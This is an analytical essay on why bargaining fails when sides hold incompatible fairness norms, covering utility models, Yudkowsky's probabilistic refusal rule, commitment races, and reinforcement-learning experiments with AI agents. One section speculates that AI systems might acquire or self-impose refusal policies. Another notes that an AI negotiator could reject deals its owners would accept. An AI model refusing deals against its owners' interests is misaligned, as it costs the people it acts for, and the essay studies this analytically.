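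Birkeland turned this idea into a model, which Birkeland and Tungodden (2013), in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, developed further. Two people divide a sum of 1. Each has an idea of the fair share for himself, $f$, and dislikes deals that depart from it. A deal that gives him a share $x$ has a utility of

$$u(x) = x - \frac{b}{2}(x - f)^2,$$

where $b$ measures how much he cares about fairness. (Birkeland and Tungodden write $\beta$ for $b/2$.) Because the shortfall is squared, a large departure from the fair share counts for much more than a small one. If talks break down, each person's utility is zero.

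A person accepts a share only if its utility is at least zero. Solving $u(x) = 0$ for the smaller root gives the lowest share he will accept:

$$x_{\min} = \frac{1 + bf - \sqrt{1 + 2bf}}{b}.$$

In the joint venture, the larger investor's fair share is 0.7 and the smaller investor's is 0.5. If both care equally about fairness, their lowest acceptable shares are:

| Fairness weight $b$ | Larger investor | Smaller investor | Is a deal possible? |
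|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes, any division |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.32 | Yes |
| 99 | 0.59 | 0.41 | Only just |
| 200 | 0.62 | 0.43 | No |

At $b = 20$, both firms accept any division that gives the larger investor between 48 and 68 percent. At $b = 200$, the smallest shares they would accept add up to more than the whole gain. A 60/40 compromise gives each firm only 10 percentage points less than it thinks fair, but the larger investor's utility is $0.6 - 100(0.1)^2 = -0.4$ and the smaller one's is $0.4 - 100(0.1)^2 = -0.6$, so both would rather have no deal.

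Birkeland and Tungodden prove, for a broad class of utility functions, that caring about fairness prevents a deal only when people disagree about what is fair. If two people's fair shares add up to more than the whole, every division leaves at least one of them short by at least half the excess. As they care more about fairness, the lowest shares they will accept rise towards their fair shares, until no division satisfies both. If their fair shares add up to exactly the whole, they can always agree, however much they care about fairness, because both accept the division they think fair. Birkeland and Tungodden leave aside fair shares that add up to less than the whole, which they think are rare because people tend to judge fairness in their own favour.

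Whether this happens in practice depends on how large $b$ is. Birkeland and Tungodden report average weights from two earlier studies. Converted to fit their formula, these are $b = 12$ in a three-round bargaining game and $b = 15.4$ in a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide the money. The joint venture fails only above about $b = 99$, more than six times either estimate. Two investors with average weights would therefore find a compromise.

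At average weights, bargaining breaks down only if the claims are further apart. In an example from Birkeland and Tungodden, two executives are dividing a bonus. The first produced four times as much as the second, but the second's product sold at a much higher price and brought in three quarters of the money. They could divide the bonus equally, by the quantity each produced, or by its value. The first executive favours quantity and claims 80 percent, while the second favours value and claims 75 percent. At $b = 16$, the lowest shares they will accept are 54 percent and 50 percent, so they can't agree.

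Birkeland and Tungodden conclude that the model predicts disagreement at reasonable weights when views of fairness are incompatible. That is too strong even for their own example. If the second executive accepted equal division while the first still claimed 80 percent, their views would remain incompatible, but their lowest acceptable shares would be 0.54 and 0.30, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. They could also agree if the first wanted equal division and the second claimed 75 percent. With claims of 80 and 75 percent, the result depends on which estimate of $b$ is right. No deal is possible at 15.4, but at 12 the lowest acceptable shares are 0.51 and 0.47, which leaves a narrow range of deals. The estimates are also averages, so two people who both care unusually strongly about fairness could fail to agree over a smaller difference.

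The model has two odd implications. It counts departures from the fair share equally in both directions, so people who care strongly about fairness also refuse offers that are too generous. At $b = 200$, the smaller investor would turn down 60 percent of the gain. Larger stakes also don't make people more willing to compromise, although Elster's remark about self-interest suggests they might. Birkeland's version multiplies the whole utility by the sum at stake, so people who refuse 40 percent of a small sum also refuse 40 percent of a fortune.

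The more serious problem is that the model assigns no fairness cost to breakdown. The larger investor thinks it deserves 0.7. A deal that gave it nothing would have a utility of $-\frac{b}{2}(0.7)^2$, which is $-49$ at $b = 200$, but breakdown, which also gives it nothing, has a utility of zero. Birkeland and Tungodden justify the zero cost by supposing that after a breakdown people carry on as if the bargaining had never happened, though they grant that this assumption is controversial. The zero cost can also follow from treating fairness as a matter of proportions, because after talks fail there is no gain to divide and a 70 percent share of it is zero.

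The possibility of breakdown depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose that breakdown carries a fraction $k$ of the fairness loss from a deal that gives a person nothing. When $b$ is very large, the money term hardly matters, and the larger investor compares $(0.7 - x)^2$ with $k(0.7)^2$. Its lowest acceptable share is then close to $0.7(1 - \sqrt{k})$, and the smaller investor's is close to $0.5(1 - \sqrt{k})$. With a lower $b$, both will accept less. The firms can therefore always agree if

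$$1.2(1 - \sqrt{k}) \le 1, \quad \text{which means} \quad k \ge \tfrac{1}{36}.$$

If each firm sees breakdown as even 3 percent as unfair as a deal that gives it nothing, there is a deal that both firms prefer to breakdown, however much they care about fairness. The general theorem rules this out by assuming that a firm's lowest acceptable share approaches the share it considers fair as it puts more weight on fairness.

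The assumption seems more reasonable for a failed joint venture, where there is no gain to divide and neither firm has taken anything from the other, than for a war. When A and B fight, one of them ends up with the whole territory, which is unfair by both their principles. If they judged that outcome as they judge a proposed border, fairness would give them a reason to settle.

When people's preferences do fit the model, explaining the other side's view to them will not bring an agreement. Proving that the other side won't move will not bring one either, because they already prefer no deal to the one on offer. They are turning down a monetary gain, but no agreement would give both sides more utility than breakdown.

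Strong feelings about fairness can also be an advantage. Birkeland and Tungodden use the Nash rule to predict the division when a deal is still possible. They show that a person getting less than his fair share gets more if he cares more about fairness. In the joint venture, two purely selfish firms would split the gain equally. If only the larger investor cares about fairness, with $b = 20$, it gets about 66 percent. If the smaller investor cares equally strongly, the larger one gets about 58 percent. At $b = 200$ on both sides, there is no deal. Each firm therefore has an incentive to care more about its principle, or to appear to, even though both lose if they care so much that no deal is possible.

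### Refusing so that low offers do not pay

A bargainer with no strong feelings about fairness may still refuse low offers so that others stop making them. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide ten dollars, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. On the standard economic analysis, a rational responder accepts a single dollar because it is better than nothing, so a rational proposer offers only that.

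Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, considers what a responder should do if the proposer can predict its decisions. Suppose the responder thinks 5 each is fair. If it accepts everything, the proposer will offer as little as possible. If it refuses everything below 5, it will get nothing from a proposer who sincerely thinks 4.99 is fair. Yudkowsky suggests accepting low offers sometimes, but rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them.

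If the proposer offers 4 and keeps 6, the responder should accept with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than $6 \times 5/6 = 5$ on average, which is what it could have had for certain by offering 5. Yudkowsky's formula for an offer of $q$ below 5 is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \left(\frac{5}{10 - q}\right)^{1.01}.$$

With an exponent of exactly 1, the proposer would get 5 on average from every offer. The slightly larger exponent makes lower offers slightly worse for it. With the probabilities rounded, the results are:

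| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 83% | 4.98 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 71% | 4.97 | 2.13 |
| 2 | 62% | 4.96 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 55% | 4.95 | 0.55 |

A proposer who knows the rule and wants only money will offer 5, and the deal will go through. Someone who sincerely thinks a 6–4 split is fair may still offer 4, and that deal fails about one time in six, even though both players know the rule and neither is bluffing. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a short essay on the rule, gives a reason for not punishing such a proposer more heavily, suggesting that the offer could be an honest mistake. Deals fail less often when the disagreement is smaller, and an offer of 4.99 fails only about once in 500 times.

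In the joint venture, the larger investor thinks a 70/30 split is fair and the smaller one thinks 50/50 is fair. If the larger investor proposes 70/30, then under the rule the smaller one should accept with a probability just under 50/70, so the deal fails about 29 percent of the time. If the smaller investor proposes 50/50, the larger one should accept with a probability just under 30/50, so the deal fails about 40 percent of the time.

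These same probabilities determined whether the firms should hold out when they were guessing each other's demands. The larger investor should ask for 70 only if it thinks its chance of success is above 71 percent, and the smaller investor's policy keeps the chance just below that. In the territorial dispute, A will hold out for 0.6 if it thinks the chance that B will accept is above one in three. To make holding out unprofitable, B must therefore refuse about two times in three, and each refusal means war. This kind of policy does more harm to the side using it when the opponent loses little from a breakdown, because that side must refuse more often.

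### Why carry out the refusal?

Refusing a low offer costs the responder money and can't change that offer. The policy of sometimes refusing low offers works only if the proposer took it into account beforehand. Yudkowsky defends it with logical decision theory, in which an agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure that others may be predicting. If the proposer has predicted how the responder's procedure treats an offer of 4, a procedure that sometimes refuses 4 can lead to better offers than one that always accepts it. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* presents occasional refusals as part of rational decision-making rather than as useful irrationality.

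The policy doesn't depend on this theory, which many economists would reject. A responder who expects to bargain again can refuse to protect its reputation, and one that can commit in advance can make the refusal automatic. All of these justifications require the proposer to know or guess the policy. Refusal deters no one if the proposer can't predict the responder and nobody else will learn what happened.

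The rule also takes the responder's view of fairness as given, without explaining where it comes from, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has derived the solution formally. He argues that the responder can't simply declare 9 its fair share, because a sensible proposer has a similar policy. If the responder accepts only 9, the proposer can offer 9 about half the time and 1 otherwise. The responder then gets 4.50 on average, less than the 5 it could have had. If everyone behaves this way, nobody gains by exaggerating, but people who sincerely disagree still lose some deals.

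A few pushovers can make the gentle version of the rule ineffective. Yudkowsky considers responders who accept an offer of 3 about 70 percent of the time, which gives the proposer 4.90 on average. If a few others accept it 90 percent of the time, they give the proposer an average of 6.30. Once more than one responder in 14 accepts that often, a proposer who can't tell them apart does better by offering everyone 3 than by offering 5. The firmer responders then have to refuse more often to make low offers unprofitable again. In one set of results Yudkowsky cites, people accepted an offer of 3 only 45 percent of the time, well below the 71 percent in his rule.

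Another experiment helps to separate policies from preferences. In a study by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher that Yudkowsky discusses, people were much more likely to accept 2 out of 10 if they knew that the proposer could not have offered more. Birkeland and Tungodden's model predicts no difference, because it gives a share of 0.2 the same utility whatever else the proposer could have offered. A policy of deterring low offers could explain the result, since deterrence has no use when the proposer had no choice. But people could also resent being treated badly, and a proposer with no choice hasn't treated them badly. The result counts against preferences that depend only on the division, but not against every account based on feelings about fairness.

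### Giving up part of the gain

Refusing at random is a crude way to discourage unfair demands, because each refusal destroys the whole gain. In an earlier post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky proposed the less wasteful method of accepting an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one.

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* gives an example in which you and another agent get 8 each if you fail to cooperate. You think a deal worth 12 to each of you is fair, while the other agent thinks you should get 11 and it should get 13. If you accept its deal, you reward it for having a view of fairness that favours itself, and others may adopt the same view. You can safely accept a deal that gives you 10 and the other agent 11. You are both better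 off than with no deal, but the other agent gets less than the 12 it would have had by accepting your terms.

In the joint venture, the smaller investor would accept less than 50 only if the larger one also got less than 50. The larger investor would accept less than 70 only if the smaller one got less than 30. A deal that gives the larger investor 49 and the smaller one 29, and throws away the remaining 22, meets both conditions. The smaller investor is certain to get 29 from this deal, but would average only about 21 by accepting a 70/30 proposal 71 percent of the time.

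In the discussion below the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each side exactly what the other thinks it should have, which would be 50 and 30. This wastes slightly less, but the larger investor gets 50 whatever it thinks the smaller one deserves. The larger investor could therefore reduce the smaller one's share without reducing its own, or threaten to. The extra waste in Yudkowsky's version removes the incentive to do this. Some waste may be unavoidable, since Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining solution can always be Pareto-optimal and also give people no reason to lie about their payoffs.

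Agents who can give up a small part of the gain in this way need not lose all of it, even if they disagree about fairness and refuse to be exploited. Total breakdown becomes likely when they can only accept or refuse an offer, or when one of them follows a cruder policy. Torges considers the objection that real opponents could fight a limited war and then negotiate again. He replies that very destructive weapons or irreversible commitments might leave them without a second chance.

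### How an AI system might come to refuse

Torges suggests several ways AI systems might come to refuse unfair offers. One is training that resembles evolution, in which systems compete and the more successful ones survive. If proposers learn which systems accept low offers, the systems that refuse them will receive better offers and may do better overall. But if proposers make the same offers however the systems respond, refusing only loses money, and training should remove the habit.

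A system trained on human bargaining may also pick up the human habit of rejecting low offers, without anyone deciding that it should. It might then go on refusing when this serves no purpose, for example when dealing with a stranger who can't predict its behaviour and will never meet it again.

The last route that Torges describes is a commitment race, in which each side tries to bind itself to a demand before the other does. A developer, or the system itself, might build in a refusal to accept less than a certain share, hoping that others will have to adjust. If only one side does this, the other can still do best by giving way. If both do it before learning of the other's commitment, they may be bound to demands that cannot both be met. Such a race gives neither side a reason to adopt the leniency of Yudkowsky's rule, because a system that sometimes accepts less puts less pressure on the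 other side.

This is all conjecture about future systems, and Torges offers no evidence that any system has acquired a refusal policy in these ways. He does explain why developers might not choose the obvious remedy, a system that accepts any Pareto-optimal agreement the other side proposes. Such a system would avoid breakdowns, but anyone who knew its policy could take nearly all the gain, so its owner would be at a disadvantage against competitors. Stastny and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in agents that could follow either of two welfare functions. When paired with a partner that would follow only one of them, the flexible agent ended up following that one.

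## Whether this is a separate cause of conflict

A insists on 0.6 of the territory and B on 0.5, so they can end up fighting even when the standard obstacles to a settlement are removed. This seems to be a cause of conflict missing from the standard list, although each explanation on the list can be stretched to cover it. If A and B would really rather fight than accept a border they consider unfair, it is also unclear whether anything has gone wrong by their own standards. Researchers who study conflict between AI systems have classified this kind of failure in several different ways.

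### How researchers on AI conflict classify it

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, kept two of Fearon's three explanations, private information and the difficulty of making credible commitments. Clifton dropped the third, indivisible stakes, because of a version of Powell's lottery in which a war simulator that both countries trust decides who gets the territory.

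Later in the same agenda, Clifton discusses disagreement about principles as a weakness in a proposed remedy. He imagines two agents that can each bind themselves to carry out a threat unless the other gives up a prize. If both do so, both carry out their threats. A more careful agent would threaten only an opponent that refuses a particular split of the prize. Both agents gain from being careful if the split gives each more than it expects from the original game. Many splits do, so the agents need a rule for choosing one, such as the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Clifton acknowledges that the scheme fails if they use different rules. Neither private information nor an inability to commit explains that failure, since it can happen between agents that agree on every payoff and can bind themselves to anything.

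Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* later added miscoordination to the list. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities.) Fearon had assumed that the sides will find a peaceful equilibrium that is good for both if one exists. Clifton assumes only that each agent maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs, which may be wrong. The essay cites a 2010 result by Kalai and co-authors, who showed that if agents can make conditional commitments and use shared lotteries, any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself alone can be an equilibrium. Good equilibria therefore exist, but there are usually many, and the agents may aim for different ones.

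Clifton's central example of miscoordination is incompatible commitments. Each agent commits to accepting only certain settlements while guessing what the other will accept, and no settlement satisfies both commitments. Clifton argues that better disclosure and stronger commitments can't fully prevent this, because agents must sometimes commit before they know what others have committed to.

The essay also considers conflicts that leave an agent no worse off by its own standards. One example is "unforgivingness", a preference for punishing an opponent indefinitely over settling on any terms but one's own. Two unforgiving agents that want different settlements will act as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to make one. A clash of fairness norms can therefore belong in either part of Clifton's scheme, depending on why the agents insist on their norms.

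Stastny and colleagues classify the failure by what the agents disagree about, regardless of why they stick to their welfare functions. They assume that each agent knows the other's rewards, which rules out private information about payoffs. They also point out that agents with incomplete information could disagree about which beliefs are reasonable, and such disagreements do not reduce to different welfare functions.

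Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "miscoordination" only for agents that share the same objective. When agents have partly conflicting interests, they call any outcome that is not Pareto-optimal a conflict. The players who get nothing in the $(4,1)/(2,2)$ game are in conflict by this definition, while Clifton would say they had miscoordinated. Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors, including information asymmetries and problems of commitment and trust, but not incompatible norms. They discuss norms under directions for research, and say conflict may arise because several reasonable solutions exist and the parties make inconsistent demands.

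The "missing focal points" problem in Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* differs from incompatible fairness norms, though it sounds similar, because it concerns why a war might escalate. Human enemies have sometimes limited their wars by respecting conspicuous lines, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. An AI opponent may have no territory or civilians, so both sides would lack an obvious place to stop. In Goldstein's game, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back if it is more than 50 percent sure that the other will. Both sides prefer the same outcome, so they have no division to argue about. Goldstein calls this a commitment problem, but neither side would gain by breaking an agreement to limit the war, so they need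 reassurance more than enforcement.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) comes closest to isolating the failure. In the model, two agents have no private information and can make fully credible commitments. Before bargaining, each can bind itself to a procedure for making demands, which may depend on the other's procedure. They can still lock in incompatible demands, such as 50 percent for one and 70 percent for the other, because DiGiovanni doesn't assume that they predict each other correctly or reach an equilibrium. The model therefore allows for the failure but doesn't show how likely it is.

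### An unknown norm as private information

If A does not know which principle B follows, A is uncertain what B will accept. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B would accept 0.4, and knows that B would accept 0.5. Demanding 0.6 is worth $(0.6 + 0.45)/2 = 0.525$ to A on average, which is more than the 0.5 it could get safely. A therefore demands 0.6, and half the time there is a war. A faced the same gamble when it did not know B's cost of fighting. If B's principle were the only thing hidden, disclosing it would prevent the war, because A would ask for 0.5 on learning that B would accept nothing less.

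But disclosure works here only because A is willing to settle for 0.5. If A also insists on its principle, learning B's principle only lets A foresee the war. Ignorance of a norm can explain a breakdown only if at least one side would have changed its demand had it known the other's norm. A test for a separate cause therefore has to define "full information" to include norms as well as payoffs. If the sides know only each other's payoffs, a failed negotiation may still be an ordinary case of private information.

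Disclosure can also fail when both sides are willing to change. In the $(4,1)/(2,2)$ game, suppose player 1 learns that player 2 plans to choose S, and player 2 learns that player 1 plans to choose B. If both adapt, player 1 switches to S, player 2 switches to B, and they get nothing again. Each needs to know how the other will respond to the clash as well as which principle the other holds.

Disagreements over fairness norms are harder to resolve than disagreements over conventions. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 to follow the American rule of moving right for emergency vehicles and another to follow the Indian rule of moving left. In simulated traffic, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Drivers don't care which side they use, so one could announce a side and the other could follow.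 In the $(4,1)/(2,2)$ game, player 1 also claims the larger payoff by announcing "I will choose B", so player 2 has a reason to announce S first.

B may also lie about its principle. If A would give way to an egalitarian, a B that would accept 0.4 has an incentive to claim to be egalitarian. Clifton suggests that AI systems could prove such claims by letting others inspect copies of them, which might give them an advantage over people. Clifton also describes an argument from economics that the toughest bargainers will reveal themselves first, to make others give in. Those who stay silent then look weaker, so the next toughest reveal themselves too, and so on. By the same reasoning, a real egalitarian would let an opponent that might yield inspect it, and an agent that refused inspection would look flexible. If inspection shows that both agents are inflexible, it only confirms that they can't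 agree.

### Insistence as a commitment

People use the word "commitment" for several problems that need different remedies. One is the inability to bind oneself to a deal, as with Stalin and the Finnish islands. Clifton calls this a "commitment inability problem" to distinguish it from incompatible commitments. Solving the inability problem can make the problem of incompatible commitments worse, because agents that can bind themselves to a peaceful deal can usually bind themselves to a demand as well.

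A commitment race is a problem of too much power to commit. Clifton compares it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and a driver can win by visibly throwing out his steering wheel. In Clifton's version, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, while each loses 10 if they crash. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. A driver should keep going only if he is more than 90 percent sure that the other will swerve. Two drivers who are both that confident will crash, even if neither has a view about who deserves to win.

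Someone who believes in a fairness principle behaves differently from someone racing to commit. If A is racing, it will bind itself to a demand just under 0.75, the most B would concede to avoid a war. If A believes in division by the odds of winning, it will ask for 0.6. If B has already bound itself to 0.5, a racing A will accept the other 0.5 because war is worth only 0.45 to A, but a believing A may still refuse. Clifton observes that a driver has less reason to throw out his steering wheel if the other driver can't see him do it, whereas someone who believes in a principle would make the same demand in secret. An experimenter could therefore distinguish the two by changing who moves first and what the other side can see.

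Another difference is that an agent in a commitment race may want to avoid learning about its opponent's commitments. DiGiovanni explains that if Bob knows Alice can't see his commitment, he gains nothing by making a high demand early to influence her. But Bob may reason the same way, and then both commit blindly. An agent that will follow its principle whatever the other side has done doesn't have this reason to avoid finding out.

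DiGiovanni uses "commitment" broadly enough to include changing one's own values, so an AI system trained to insist on equal shares has a commitment to them. This broad usage is useful because a developer might train a system to care about fairness in order to make it a tougher bargainer. The developer would be in a race, even though the system sincerely held the principle. Persuading developers to wait until they know what others are doing could prevent the clash before training, but it would not change systems already trained. There would also be no race to slow down if a system picked up its principle from human examples, without anyone seeking a bargaining advantage.

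The objection is strongest when a responder refuses low offers to deter them. That refusal is strategic and depends on the proposer predicting it, so it is a commitment in the ordinary sense. Even then, the problem is not that the responder can't keep a deal, and a court that enforces deals would not stop it from refusing low offers.

### Principles that admit no compromise

A and B can draw the border anywhere, but they may care about something they can't divide. Suppose A assigns a value of 1 to a border at 0.6 and 0 to every other outcome, including war, and B does the same for a border at 0.5. The sides are then competing for a single prize, which is to have their own principle decide the border.

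An even lottery between the two borders is worth 0.5 to each side and war is worth nothing, so both should accept the draw if a court will enforce the result. In this case the objection is right, and Powell's remedy for indivisible stakes works because of how these agents value outcomes. The earlier A and B instead judged a lottery by the average share it gave them, so they could disagree about its odds just as they disagreed about the border.

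Lotteries do not help people who fit Birkeland and Tungodden's model. Take the joint venture with the fairness weight at $b = 200$, where the firms can't agree on any division. The larger investor's utility is 0.7 from its own terms and $0.5 - 100(0.2)^2 = -3.5$ from the smaller one's. It will accept a lottery between the two only if the chance $q$ of getting its own terms satisfies

$$0.7q - 3.5(1-q) \ge 0, \quad \text{which means} \quad q \ge 0.83.$$

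The smaller investor's utility is 0.5 from its own terms and $-3.7$ from the larger investor's, so it needs at least an 88 percent chance of getting its own. No lottery between the two sets of terms can give both firms the chance they need. A lottery between other divisions would not help either, because in this model a person never prefers a gamble between divisions to getting their average for certain. A lottery can therefore be acceptable to both firms only if some division is.

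The objection about indivisibility therefore applies to agents that treat their principle as an all-or-nothing prize and will accept the result of a draw. If an agent would also refuse the draw, there may be no outcome that both sides prefer to breakdown. Clifton similarly argues that if two factions can't share a holy site and nothing could compensate either for losing it, a war over the site is not inefficient for them.

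### Breakdown that both sides prefer

At $b = 200$, the two firms have no deal that both prefer to breakdown. Clifton defines costly conflict as an outcome that everyone involved likes less than some other available outcome. If fairness counts as part of what the firms want, the failed joint venture does not meet this definition. It wastes 100 in money, but the firms are like a buyer and a seller whose prices do not overlap, so Fearon's puzzle of why parties miss a deal they would both prefer does not arise.

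The objection that both sides prefer breakdown to every available deal succeeds wherever it applies, but a critic can't combine it with the objection about private information to explain the same breakdown. If both sides prefer breakdown, they would choose it even with full information, so hidden norms did not cause it. If disclosing the norms would have produced a deal, at least one side did not prefer breakdown to every available deal.

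The objection also applies only to people who refuse because they dislike unfair deals. Bargainers who hold out because they expect the other side to yield will regret the result, and responders who refuse as a deterrent make a sacrifice. Clifton concedes in a footnote that agents who follow Yudkowsky's rule are inefficient under the definition, even if they avoid catastrophe.

The objection risks being true by definition, because we can describe any refusal as a preference for refusing. We need evidence of that preference other than the refusal itself. An agent that gives way as soon as it learns that its opponent won't move did not prefer breakdown. An agent that turns down a final offer in secret, with no future dealings to protect, is more likely to have preferred it.

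When an agent bargains for someone else, whether breakdown is wasteful also depends on whose preferences count. Suppose the owners of the two firms care only about money and let AI systems negotiate for them. A system that turns down 40 percent of the gain then costs its owner that money, however much the system dislikes the deal. Breakdown could therefore be efficient by the negotiators' preferences but inefficient by the owners'.

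Most agents would also be less extreme than this. Clifton thinks complete unforgivingness is unlikely on its face, although he cites a model by Abreu and Sethi in which some such agents survive evolution because more rational bargaining has disadvantages of its own. Milder preferences shrink the range of acceptable deals, which makes other failures more likely. At $b = 20$, the investors can still agree, but on fewer divisions than selfish investors could, so a bluff or a wrong guess is more likely to leave them with nothing.

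### What each remedy leaves behind

The effect of a remedy depends on why the sides insist. The table shows the problem that remains when each remedy is used alone. "Payoffs" means material payoffs, such as money or land.

| Why the sides insist | Disclose payoffs | Disclose norms | Enforce deals | Allow lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each expects the other to agree | Wrong guesses about the other's demand | Uncertainty about who will adapt | Wrong guesses, with no deal to enforce | Wrong guesses, with more options to choose between |
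| Each prefers no deal to an unfair one | Refusal | Refusal, which both now foresee | Refusal | Refusal, unless each treats its principle as an all-or-nothing prize and will honour the draw |
| Each refuses low offers to deter them | Refusal of any offer below a norm the proposer does not know | Refusal of offers that the proposer sincerely thinks fair | Refusal, or a smaller loss if the sides agree to give up part of the gain | Refusal, because splitting the difference rewards larger demands |

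A coin toss does little for the deterrent bargainers because it encourages exaggerated proposals. If the smaller investor always agreed to toss a coin between the two firms' proposals, the larger one could raise its average from 60 to 70 by proposing 90 for itself instead of 70. The smaller investor would have to refuse some coin tosses for the same reason it refuses some offers.

Enforcement can reduce the loss for these bargainers. In Yudkowsky's less wasteful scheme, both investors give up part of the gain, and each needs assurance that the other won't secretly recover it later. A court could provide that assurance.

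### The sense in which it is separate

Clifton sorts conflicts by whether they can happen in equilibrium, where each side correctly predicts the other's strategy and makes its best response. A clash of norms is not a separate category by this test, because the same norms and demands can be in or out of equilibrium. Suppose A's norm leads it to demand 0.6 and B's leads it to demand 0.5. If each makes its demand because it expects the other to yield, they are not in equilibrium, since either would do better to give way. If both would rather have war than an unfair border, the same demands are an equilibrium.

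Incompatible fairness norms do not have their own mechanism. Drivers in Chicken can misjudge each other without thinking about fairness, people can prefer a fight out of spite, and a shop can refuse to haggle so that other customers won't try. The norms explain why the sides make their particular demands and why those demands conflict. This partly meets Powell's request for a theory of how the sides end up in a bad outcome, but the theory still has to explain why they don't move from those demands.

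Under any of the three accounts, the dispute could continue even with the standard obstacles removed. To end it, at least one side has to adapt, or the two have to adopt a common principle or procedure. But they may also disagree about which procedure to use for choosing between principles. Clifton suggests layers of conditional commitments, each specifying how to bargain if the one below fails, but agents could disagree about those too.

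Incompatible norms are therefore a separate cause of conflict on Fearon's list. On Clifton's longer list, they can produce either miscoordination or a conflict that the sides prefer. A mediator who finds that A and B have incompatible norms still has to find out why each side insists on its own norm.

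## Experiments with independently trained agents

Stastny and colleagues built pairs of simple artificial agents to bargain with each other, chose the norm each agent followed and made sure that each knew the other's payoffs. This control let them study why two sides insist on different terms, which a mediator can only guess.

Each training run produces two agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. Each agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing its next action based on what has happened so far. In self-play, two agents from the same run play each other. Cross-play pairs agents from different runs, which imitates a meeting between systems that different owners trained. Stastny and colleagues also compare cross-play between agents that share a norm with cross-play between agents that don't. This comparison distinguishes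 losses caused by separate training from losses caused by a clash of norms.

### The four games

Two of the games have one obvious way to cooperate. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid picking up red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The pair therefore does best if each agent collects only its own colour.

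The other two are bargaining problems. Iterated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky repeats the $(4,1)/(2,2)$ game many times. Neither player can gain from a mismatch, so neither is tempted to cheat.

The asymmetric bargaining Coin Game combines a bargaining problem with a temptation to cheat. Two coins appear at the same time. The agents can collect the Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, while only the agent of the matching colour can collect the Disagreement coin. The total reward is highest if the agents always collect the Cooperation coin, but one of them benefits more from it. Under a norm based on equality as well as total reward, the agent that benefits less may sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

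### Two ways of learning to cooperate

Both learning methods were already known to produce cooperation in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the method known as LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy as if its partner's policy were fixed. A LOLA learner takes into account that its partner is learning too. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the numbers that determine the two policies and $V_1$ is agent 1's expected reward, an ordinary learner tries to increase $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, while a LOLA learner tries to increase

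$$V_1(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2),$$

where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the step agent 2 would take next to improve its own reward. Since that step depends on how agent 1 behaves, agent 1 can learn behaviour that makes cooperation pay for its partner. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, Foerster and colleagues found that ordinary learners ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA learners discovered tit-for-tat, cooperating with a partner that cooperates and answering defection with defection.

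Unlike a LOLA learner, which pursues only its own reward, an agent using approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) has to be given a norm. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) presents amTFT, which is designed for games in which cooperating takes a long sequence of moves. The agent learns a cooperative policy and a punishment policy. During play, it calculates how much its partner gained by deviating from the cooperative policy and keeps a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the agent punishes its partner for long enough to wipe out the gain, then returns to cooperation.

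In the original version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's algorithm, the cooperative policy maximises the sum of the two agents' rewards. They assumed that all such policies divide the total in the same way. They noted that otherwise the agents would also have to agree on how to split the gains, and left that problem for others. They wrote that the same algorithm could use a different goal for cooperation once somebody had chosen one.

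Stastny and colleagues gave different agents different goals. One version is utilitarian. The other is inequity-averse and maximises

$$w^{\text{IA}} = V_1 + V_2 - \beta \cdot \mathbb{E}\,|e_1 - e_2|,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are running totals of each agent's recent rewards and $\beta$ sets the penalty for a gap between them. With a large enough penalty, this norm favours $(2,2)$ over $(4,1)$.

In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft of the study, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues explain that they chose these two norms largely for convenience, because standard reinforcement learning can optimise both, while the Nash product would have been harder to use. A developer may well choose a norm for the same practical reason, but it is still a choice about fairness. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (October 2026) describes the decision between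 maximising a product of gains and equalising them as "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser".

### A score that does not take sides

Measuring success by total reward would favour the utilitarian agents. Two inequity-averse agents that always match on S have done exactly what they set out to do, but their total is 4 out of a possible 5. Measuring success by equality would penalise the utilitarians instead. Stastny and colleagues therefore score an outcome $x$ by every welfare function $w$ used in the experiment, and keep the highest result as the normalised score:

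$$\text{score}(x) = \max_{w}\; \frac{w(x) - w(d)}{w_{\text{best}} - w(d)}.$$

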